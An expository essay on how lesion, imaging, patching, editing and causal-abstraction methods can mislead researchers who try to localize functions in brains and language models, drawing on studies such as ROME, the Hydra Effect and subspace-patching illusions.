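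A neuropsychologist who saw only those two results might infer one module for concrete words and another for abstract words. The network had neither module. Both kinds of word used all the same connections, and the labour was divided between making a first guess and correcting it. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that a system isn't uniform, but weak evidence that its divisions match the experimenter's categories. Plaut also found that lesions of equal size in the same place varied widely in how they affected the two kinds of word, so a researcher who selects the most striking patients may be selecting chance variation.

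### From activity back to function

Brain scanning lets neuroscientists look for functions in healthy people. The dead salmon study showed that a careless analysis can find activity where there is none, but real activity can be misleading too. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) criticized a habit he called reverse inference. Researchers see activity in a region that was active during some mental process in earlier studies, and infer that the same process is happening now. For example, one team scanned people as they punished cheats in an economic game. The team saw activity in the dorsal striatum, a region associated with reward, and inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding.

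As a deduction this is a fallacy, because other processes may activate the same region. Poldrack compares it with Peirce's abduction and thinks it can be useful for discovery. Bayes' rule gives its strength. For a function F and a region that is active,

P(F | active) = P(active | F) × P(F) / [P(active | F) × P(F) + P(active | not F) × P(not F)]

P(F) is the probability, before anyone looks at the scan, that F was involved. The formula also requires P(active | not F), which is how often the region is active when F is not involved. Studies of F alone can't measure this.

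Poldrack estimated it for the inference from activity in Broca's area to language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity within a cube 20 millimetres wide:

| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1 per cent, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5 per cent. If language was as likely as not beforehand, activity raises its probability from 0.5 to

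0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085) = 0.69

The odds rise from even to about 2.3 to 1. This Bayes factor of 2.3 is weak evidence by the usual convention, under which moderate evidence starts at 3. Even starting odds are also generous, because language made up only 27 per cent of the comparisons in the database. Among the comparisons in which the region, the brain's most famous language area, was active, fewer than half involved language (166 out of 365, or 45 per cent).

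The calculation depends on the size of the region. The Bayes factor rose to 4.5 with a 4-millimetre cube and fell to 1.7 with a 40-millimetre cube. The calculation also depends on the database's broad categories, which may not correspond to what the brain does. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) addresses this problem by combining many studies and testing whether patterns of activity can predict the mental processes involved. This puts a region's activity in the context of all the other tasks that activate it.

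The same arithmetic applies to labelled features in a language model. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active in 90 per cent of deceptive answers and 5 per cent of honest ones, and that 1 answer in 100 is deceptive. When the feature is active, the probability of deception is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 per cent. Even if the label is a good summary of the texts that activate the feature most, an alarm triggered by the feature would be false about six times out of seven.

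### Lesions in a microprocessor

Nobody fully knows how a brain works, so it is hard to check what lesion studies miss. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

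They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games.

If removing a transistor stops Donkey Kong but not the other two games, the transistor satisfies both premises of the localization argument. Jonas and Kording still call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading", because the transistors make up simple devices, such as adders for binary digits, that any program can use. Which transistors a game requires depends on the details of its program, so the result is unlikely to carry over to a fourth game.

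The method correctly found which transistors each game needed, but it missed the entire explanation a computer science student would give, which is that the processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to the arithmetic unit, stores the result and moves on to the next instruction. Better lesions would not have helped, because each one already removed exactly one transistor without damaging connections passing through the site, and the chip could not reorganize itself afterwards.

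The problem was largely the choice of functions, since no part of the chip has the job of running Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording think they could have learned more from lesions if they had been able to make the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. They also accept that removing a larger part, such as the separate graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. The experiment shows that both premises can hold, with perfect data, for a function that has no location. It doesn't show that localization fails in brains, because, as Jonas and Kording point out, a large mammal's brain has far more specialized parts than this processor.

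Correctly locating a function can explain very little about how it works. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. She selects those that no longer display video properly and finds that they all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she can't explain how it produces a picture.

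### What neuroscience has established when its methods agree

Despite these problems, nobody seriously doubts that the brain has specialized regions. The best evidence comes from cases in which several methods with different weaknesses produce the same result.

The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, is the clearest case. Early in the twentieth century, Tatsuji Inouye and Gordon Holmes examined soldiers with bullet and shrapnel wounds to this area and found that the position of a wound predicted which part of the visual field the soldier could no longer see. In 1968, Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin placed electrodes on the same region in a blind woman. Stimulating different points made her see spots of light in different places, roughly matching a map based on the soldiers' wounds. Recordings from cells in animals, and later brain scans of people, produced the same kind of map.

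A wound may cut passing fibres, an electric current may spread to other regions, and a scan only measures activity. These separate errors are very unlikely to produce maps that match point by point. The agreement is convincing because the maps are detailed. The methods could much more easily agree by accident on a vague claim, such as that vision is somewhere at the back of the brain.

Evidence about where the brain processes faces also comes from several methods. Some people with damage to the underside of the temporal lobe can no longer recognize faces. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used scans to identify a region there, in the fusiform gyrus, that responds more to faces than to other objects. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated this region in a patient who had electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy. The patient said the doctor's face changed shape, while other objects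 changed little. Sham stimulation, in which no current flowed, had no such effect.

Surgeons rely on this kind of evidence. During some brain tumour operations, the patient stays awake and talks while the surgeon stimulates the cortex. The surgeon then avoids cutting where stimulation interrupts speech. In 2012, Philip De Witt Hamer and colleagues combined results for 8,091 patients and found severe lasting deficits after 3.4 per cent of operations with such mapping and 8.2 per cent of those without it. The patients were not assigned at random, so other differences between hospitals may account for some of the gap, but the maps still seem accurate enough to guide surgery.

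The agreement supports a claim about location, namely that a given region contributes to a given function and that disturbing it has certain effects. Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, calls such work premechanistic. It narrows down where and when a mechanism operates, but to describe the mechanism, researchers must also explain how the parts there interact to produce the result. Van Bree suggests testing that explanation by asking whether researchers could look at the parts, apply the proposed rules, and predict what the system will compute.

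### Where a language model keeps a fact

Interpretability researchers took up the search for locations with far better instruments. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores a fact such as the Space Needle's being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations.
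2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so that it will probably lose the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one activation restored from the normal run, and see how much of the answer returns.

effect = P("Seattle", noise with one activation restored) − P("Seattle", noise)

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last word of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the neurons' contribution at that word, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads. They proposed that neurons in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes processing its name, and that attention heads in later layers carry the information to the end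 of the sentence.

They then tested this hypothesis by trying to change facts at the proposed location. Their editing method, ROME, treats the weights of one layer's neurons as a lookup table, where the pattern of activations for "Space Needle" is the key and the layer's output is the value. ROME calculates a small change to the weights that gives this key a new value, such as one that makes the model answer "Paris", while disturbing other entries as little as possible.

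In GPT-2 XL, the edited model preferred the new answer in 100 per cent of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, it still preferred the right answer 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. When Meng and colleagues edited the middle layers at the last word of the subject, the edits carried over best to new wordings. They took this as confirmation that the facts are in the place tracing had identified.

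In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) noticed that the agreement between tracing and editing was between averages. Both methods could favour the middle layers on average without agreeing about any particular fact. So although the methods are different, their agreement may be weaker evidence than the kind that supports the map of the visual cortex. The paper therefore compares the two methods fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, answered correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range normally edited.

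If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work better at layers with a large tracing effect. They didn't. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the success of edits each factor could account for:

| Information used to predict success | Share of variation explained |
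|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which may have left little variation in success to predict. But the result held with other editing methods, another model and other measures of success, including how well an edit carried over to new wordings. They then made the editing task more like tracing. In the closest version, they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, and the tracing effect still added only about 3 percentage points to the variation explained.

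Their explanation is that tracing identifies which activations carry the fact when the model answers normally, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough change in one layer may override what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer *can* hold the fact, but not that it did so before the edit. The tracing results may still be correct, but editing does not independently confirm them, as it had seemed to.

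### Editing at random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit is evidence of where a function is located. They started from an earlier result about truthfulness in Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights and 1,024 attention heads. Researchers had used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adjusting the output of those heads made the model more truthful.

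When Wang and Veitch made the same kind of adjustment to 16 random sets of 16 heads, the chosen heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), but the comparison was unfair and doesn't establish that location matters. The adjustment for each head came from the same activations that researchers had used to choose the heads, so a head with a poor probe also got a poor adjustment. The random heads might have done as well with adjustments that suited them.

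Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. Editing the chosen heads made the model about as truthful as retraining that could alter all the heads. But editing random heads often worked just as well, so the chosen heads' success is not strong evidence for the location. They then edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time and found 5 that matched the full retraining, none of which had high probe accuracy.

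The edit would probably have succeeded even if truthfulness had no special connection with the chosen heads, so it was not a severe test in Mayo's sense, and its success is almost no evidence about location. The experiment covers only one behaviour in one model, and the chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. A fact about one building may also be more localized than a general tendency to tell the truth. But any editing study could use the same control. Evidence for a location should come from comparing the best edit there with the best edits elsewhere.

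The lesson may also apply to brains. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning can learn from each other, cites results of this kind to challenge how neuroscientists often conclude that neurons are responsible for a behaviour because stimulating or silencing them changes it. Neuroscientists can't search for the best possible stimulation at each of a thousand random sites in a brain to see how unusual the chosen site is.

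Researchers still use causal tracing, but with more checks. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the traces in Gemma-2-2B, a newer model with about 2 billion weights, and used them to choose layers 3 to 10 for editing. It also made the same 1,000 edits in each of eight candidate ranges and compared the results, a sensible precaution if tracing can't be trusted to predict where edits work. It is unclear how far the findings extend beyond facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing research concerns simple facts because they are convenient: they have a clear subject, a clear answer and established ways to score the result. The middle layers might be important for facts like these and much less so for other things a model learns.

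### Compensation after ablation

Besides crediting a function to a part that doesn't perform it, researchers can overlook a part that does, because damaging it may have little effect if other parts compensate. The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit were an early example in a small model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation in a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts.

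They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation might also disrupt the later layers. For most layers and prompts it was smaller, because later layers changed in ways that made up for part of the loss:

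total loss = direct contribution lost − compensation

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the loss. If an attention layer there had been adding 1 point to the logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.3. Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that began to contribute more. The rest came from late neuron layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit, and lowered it less when the answer had less support.

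Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would have a similar effect to dropout. They also warn that a network may compensate best for the loss of its more important parts. If so, a researcher who ranks parts by ablation could put some of the most important ones near the bottom.

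Backups are even easier to miss, because removing one changes little while the main parts still work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes the main heads first and measures how much more each remaining head then matters. It tests the method on GPT-2 small, where researchers had already identified eight backups for the three name movers. Ordinary ablation ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 60 per cent of the time, not much better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The new method did so 94 per cent of the time. However, a researcher must already know the main heads to use it, and in an unfamiliar circuit a strong backup may also mask the effect of removing one of those.

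The word "backup" suggests a part that stays inactive until something fails. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for a rival explanation, in which the part is a "counterweight" that already opposes a signal in the undamaged model. When researchers remove that signal, the opposition stops, which looks as if the part is helping.

The two explanations predict different responses to partial damage. A part that switches on in an emergency should stay at its normal level until the damage reaches some threshold. A counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion weights, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons whose signal accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then varied this signal by a dose λ.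 At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite statement. Their claim is that the contribution E of a later part follows a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part's contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −0.6. In the normal model the part contributes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it slightly opposes the right answer. Without the signal it contributes 0.5. An ordinary ablation would compare only these two values, so the part would seem to be compensating for the lost signal.

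Of 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the team could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. These results are good evidence against a sudden switch but weaker evidence for an exact straight line, because, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, another smooth curve might have fitted as well. They studied a single true-or-false task, and chose parts whose weights were already visibly connected with words for truth and falsity.

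Their scale also shows a problem with ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 4, halfway between them. Setting the neuron to zero is meant to delete the signal, but it pushes the activation past the value for "false", to a dose of −2. For the true statement, this reverses the signal and doubles its strength. Replacing the activation with its average over many texts usually comes closer to neutral, but it can still be far off for individual statements.

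Counterweights may not account for all compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the response to damage into weaker suppression by parts that had opposed the answer, greater support from other parts, and a small correction for the way the model rescales its activations before the output. When ten heads that retrieve information were removed from GPT-2 XL, the response restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from greater support. With twenty or more heads removed, greater support contributed at least twice as much as weaker suppression. The two studies used different models and tasks and define their categories differently. A counterweight with a positive "own" value, like the one in the example, can move from opposing the answer to supporting it, so some of the extra support might still come from a fixed response of this kind. Measuring the remaining parts at several intermediate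 doses in GPT-2 XL would help to show whether it does.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also found that compensation can occur even when no parts are deleted. In a smaller model, Pythia-410M, coarsely rounding the weights of the retrieval heads left the heads working but reduced their contribution, and other parts again made up some of the difference. None of these experiments used a model with more than 9 billion weights, so it is still unknown how much, or by which route, larger models compensate.

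## When an intervention works for the wrong reason

Compensation can make an important part of a network look unimportant. An intervention can also mislead when it succeeds, because it may change the behaviour exactly as a hypothesis predicts even though the network doesn't normally work the way the hypothesis describes.

The risk is greatest when researchers patch a single direction and not a whole part. Many features seem to be spread over many neurons, so researchers look for a direction that carries the feature and copy only what lies along it. If a is the activation on the input they copy from, b is the activation on the input they copy into, and v is a direction of length one, then

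patched activation = b + (v · a − v · b) v

Patching along a direction v changes only the activation's component along v. One way to find v is distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction by training until patching along it changes the outputs as intended. This training would select any direction with that effect, whatever the reason for it. So even if the patch works on new inputs, that alone doesn't show that the network uses v to represent the feature.

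### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the inference can fail. Suppose part of a network produces two numbers. The first is 4 if Mary's name comes first in the sentence and 0 if John's does, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second would change the answer if it rose, but it is 0 for every sentence. The activation is therefore (4, 0) for one order of names and (0, 0) for the other. A researcher patches from the first kind of sentence into the second:

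| What the researcher copies | Patched activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | (4, 0) | none |
| The second number | (0, 0) | none |
| Both numbers | (4, 0) | none |
| Only the diagonal | (2, 2) | the answer changes |

The diagonal is v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The two activations differ by 4/√2 along it, and adding that much of v to (0, 0) gives (2, 2). A difference of 4 in the first number has moved the second number to 2, a value no ordinary sentence would produce there. The diagonal responds to the order of the names and controls the answer, but it gets these two properties from two unrelated directions, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected and dormant. The patch therefore doesn't prove that the diagonal carries the order, even though it appears to.

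Training would tend to find this diagonal. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, a difference of D moves the activation along the dormant direction by D × sin α × cos α. This reaches its maximum, D/2, at 45 degrees.

The table also suggests a way to detect the problem, since copying the whole activation does nothing but copying part of it changes the answer. The effect should also disappear if the researcher removes the disconnected part of v and patches along the rest.

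### Evidence from the indirect object task

Makelov and colleagues ran these checks on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The neurons of layer 8 were a good place to look for a misleading direction because they lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that read those heads' position signal, but earlier work had found that they contribute little to the task. The layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only a 768-dimensional vector to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activations can't affect anything later in the model.

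The team trained one direction in these neurons and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, and tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates. The score is the share of the original logit difference that the patch removes. A score above 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What the team patched | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
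|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected portion only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected portion only | 0% | 13.9% |

The results for the neurons follow the pattern of the two-number example. Patching along the trained direction removes nearly half of the logit difference, but removing the disconnected portion eliminates most of that effect, and patching all the neurons makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, the first three patches have similar effects, though "disconnected" there means only that the name movers' queries don't depend on that portion. Other evidence supports the residual-stream direction. Its cosine similarity to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads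 also write to it.

A different explanation could also fit the results for the neurons. The layer might contain two real signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out, and the patch would change only one of them. In the two-number example, the sum and the difference of the two directions are such a pair. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out for any given layer, but they think it unlikely. They argue that nearly every layer of neurons between two parts that communicate through the residual stream should contain a direction of this kind, and that it would be surprising if all those layers held signals that cancelled exactly. As a null model, they also replaced the layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such a patch can work without relying on anything the layer learned.

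The same mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers where tracing doesn't find it. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found that ROME's edits to layers 20 to 35 were close to an intervention along a single direction. The edits almost completely stopped working when they removed the disconnected portion of that direction, so an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway.

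### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a disconnected portion is nearly unavoidable, because inputs make activations vary in certain directions and not all of that variation has to matter to the next step. Patching whole neurons has the same property. They conclude that a disconnected portion is no reason to reject a direction.

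They support this with a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. It copies a number x to its output by way of three hidden numbers:

hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The signal goes through the third number. Patching that number from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives an output of 5, as it should. Patching along the diagonal of the first two numbers gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The diagonal is supposed to be an illusion, unlike the third number's direction, which is supposed to be genuine. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected portion of the third number's direction, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the genuine direction failed the test.

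Wu and colleagues got 1.8 because removing the disconnected portion shortens the direction, and they used it at that shortened length. Scaled back to length one, as the patching formula requires, the genuine direction gives 5 and passes. However, the diagonal also gives 5 at length one, and at its shortened length it gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction's 1.8. The test therefore can't identify the right direction in this network at either length. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden numbers gives the diagonal the role of the third one. The language model suits the test better because its neurons affect the residual stream in 768 dimensions instead of one, and there the test did separate the two trained directions.

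Wu and colleagues also think that the reported cases came from poor training and evaluation. Patching the direction in the neurons made the model choose the other name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. They note that a patch can remove a large share of the logit difference without changing the model's answer. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference. This holds for a near tie, but the model usually favours the right name much more strongly in this task. At the average logit difference of 3.5, it favours the right name by 33 to 1, and removing 46.7 per cent of the difference lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several parts usually contribute to a signal, so three parts with effects of this size could together reverse the answer.

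The objection to a second experiment is stronger. To show the effect in factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained on one pair only has to switch the model's answer from one location to the other, and many directions might do that without representing anything about location. Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse this design.

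### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small and found 4 per cent accuracy in the neurons and 70 per cent in the residual stream. Both groups conclude that the layer-8 neurons do little for this task and that the residual stream carries the order of the names. They disagree about how to interpret a patch that works well through a normally dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues would call its success misleading, while Wu and colleagues would call it evidence of latent causal structure.

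One experiment could settle whether better training removes the problem. Researchers would take a layer that a task doesn't need, train a direction there on many varied examples, check whether it reaches high accuracy on new ones, and then repeat the test with random weights in that layer. If they still found accurate directions, poor training could not be the cause, but if they found none, the reply would be largely right. Existing results are mixed, because the direction in the neurons carried over to new sentences but rarely changed the answer.

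No such experiment can decide whether the network *uses* a dormant pathway. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a standard for deciding this (Geiger and Icard also worked on the reply). For part of a system to represent a property, the part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. The diagonal in the two-number example carries information about the order of the names, but that information affects the answer only when a researcher intervenes. The diagonal therefore fails the second condition, even though researchers can use it to control the network.

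### Comparing a network with an algorithm

So far, the prediction has been that patching the feature should change the answer. Causal abstraction extends this to a whole algorithm. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and says which activations correspond to each variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the variables and on the corresponding activations always have matching results.

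Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being "same" or "different". Two matching shapes and two matching faces get a yes, as do two different shapes and two different faces. With each object coded as 0 or 1, a natural algorithm is:

1. B₁ = 1 if x₁ and x₂ are the same, otherwise 0.
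2. B₂ = 1 if x₃ and x₄ are the same, otherwise 0.
3. Answer yes if B₁ = B₂.

A simplified version of their network has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

It answers yes if h₁ + h₂ equals h₃ + h₄. The proposed map matches B₁ to h₁ and h₂ together, with B₁ = 1 when h₁ = h₂, and matches B₂ to h₃ and h₄ in the same way.

One test of the map for B₁ uses the base input (1, 1, 0, 0), for which the answer is yes, and the source input (1, 0, 1, 1), for which B₁ = 0. Setting B₁ to 0 while the algorithm runs on the base input changes its answer to no. The matching change in the network is to copy h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 from the source run. The sums are then 1 and 0, so the network also answers no. This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an algorithm to predict the result. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share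 of such tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The network passes all 256 tests, one for each pairing of the 16 possible base inputs with the 16 possible sources.

A wrong map scores lower. If the researcher claims that h₁ alone corresponds to B₁, and copies only h₁, the network passes 168 of the 256 tests, or 65.6 per cent. The network's ordinary answers are the same whichever map the researcher proposes, so the researcher can detect the error only by intervening.

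Groups of neurons in a trained network rarely match an algorithm this neatly. When Geiger and others trained a network on this task, no grouping of its neurons matched the algorithm, but they found a match after rotating the activations so that each new coordinate mixed many neurons. The rotation is one example of an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. Researchers swap some of the new coordinates between runs, then convert the result back to the original coordinates. Distributed alignment search trains such a map.

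### When any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that performs it, for interventions that use values from real inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
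2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information is lost.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network does the task correctly.

The second assumption means, roughly, that an activation identifies its input. The map can therefore compute the value of each of the algorithm's variables from the activation and put each value in its own coordinate. The third assumption guarantees that some activation produces the answer the algorithm predicts after a swap, and the map can convert the swapped coordinates into that activation. The map then runs the algorithm itself, and the network only has to give different inputs different activations.

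The first, fourth and fifth assumptions are easy to accept in the usual cases. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding in computer arithmetic. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so the team also trained some maps. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights and a simple algorithm for the indirect object task, with one variable for the order of the names. With a flexible map, itself an eight-layer neural network, the algorithm could be aligned with the 410-million model at close to 100 per cent accuracy at every stage of the model's training, including before it began. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learn the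 task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

The maps' accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, which suggests that the maps had memorized facts about particular names. On the task with two pairs of objects, flexible maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy with random networks, but accuracy for one algorithm, which only copies the first object before computing the answer, stayed near 50 per cent with every map the team tried. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful defence, but not a guarantee.

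One reply is that researchers should restrict which maps they allow. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a permitted class of maps, so "the network implements this algorithm" is incomplete until the researcher says which maps are allowed. Hilary Putnam raised this problem in philosophy in 1988, when he argued that, on a lax enough definition of implementation, every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer. If only rotations are allowed, predicting a match is much riskier, and the claim now includes that the network stores the variable in a form that a rotation can separate from everything else.

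The restriction to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false. Some small networks store sequences in forms that no linear map can separate. Sutter and colleagues note that a method which assumes linear storage can't by itself show that storage is linear. One of their results does favour linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's skill at the task, while the most flexible maps scored near 100 per cent throughout. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument, and they know of no principled way to choose between a simple map with lower accuracy and a complicated one with higher accuracy.

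A further limit applies to every class of maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is. Locating the variables requires a separate claim about which activations belong to which variable.

### Spurious matches with linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions is not enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for an algorithm that no competent model of English would use: if the subject is a man, use a singular verb, and if it is a woman, use a plural one. The language model Pythia-1B doesn't write "the woman are". They still found a map under which swapping the supposed gender variable strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs. The map was a rotation followed by a linear stretch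 of just two coordinates.

The map had joined a direction that distinguishes men from women to one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. This resembles the diagonal of Makelov and colleagues, but neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. The model may well use the gender direction elsewhere, to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses the second direction for ordinary plurals. So the reply that disconnected portions are harmless doesn't cover this case. The team proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two directions separate their cases cleanly enough, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

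A more plausible proposal than the gender algorithm came from a published benchmark, which suggested that Llama 3.1 8B might have a variable for carrying in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If the model has a variable for this, replacing its value with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

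*Parasite Features* gives three reasons to distrust that success:

- When the team moved activations around the two coordinates and recorded the answers, sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. In a genuine case, the agreement of verbs with singular and plural subjects, the two directions lined up.
- Removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random pairs left it at about 99.1. Compensation could hide some of the damage, as the team acknowledges.
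- Similar maps could make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no correct method of addition would do.

The last result is the most informative because it shows that the search would also have succeeded with a wrong algorithm. Researchers can use the same control elsewhere by training maps for algorithms they know the network doesn't follow. High accuracy for the favoured algorithm is good evidence only if these algorithms score much lower.

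### Averages that hide opposite effects

Even a genuine effect may not be present on every input. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes two cases. In the first, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for the indirect object task as a whole, but it was active for only one of the two orders of names. In the second, a direction was added to a model's activations to steer its behaviour. Stronger steering smoothly increased the intended answers on average, but it pushed the model the opposite way on a significant fraction of examples.

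If an intervention raises the logit difference by 3 on 70 sentences and lowers it by 2 on the other 30, the average is a rise of 1.5, but the claim that the direction promotes the right answer would be false for those 30 sentences. Interchange intervention accuracy is also an average. The wrong map in the example with four neurons passed 65.6 per cent of its tests overall, but 87.5 per cent when the source began with 1, 0 and only 25 per cent when it began with 0, 1. Those two figures show that h₁ detects only one of the two ways in which a pair can differ.

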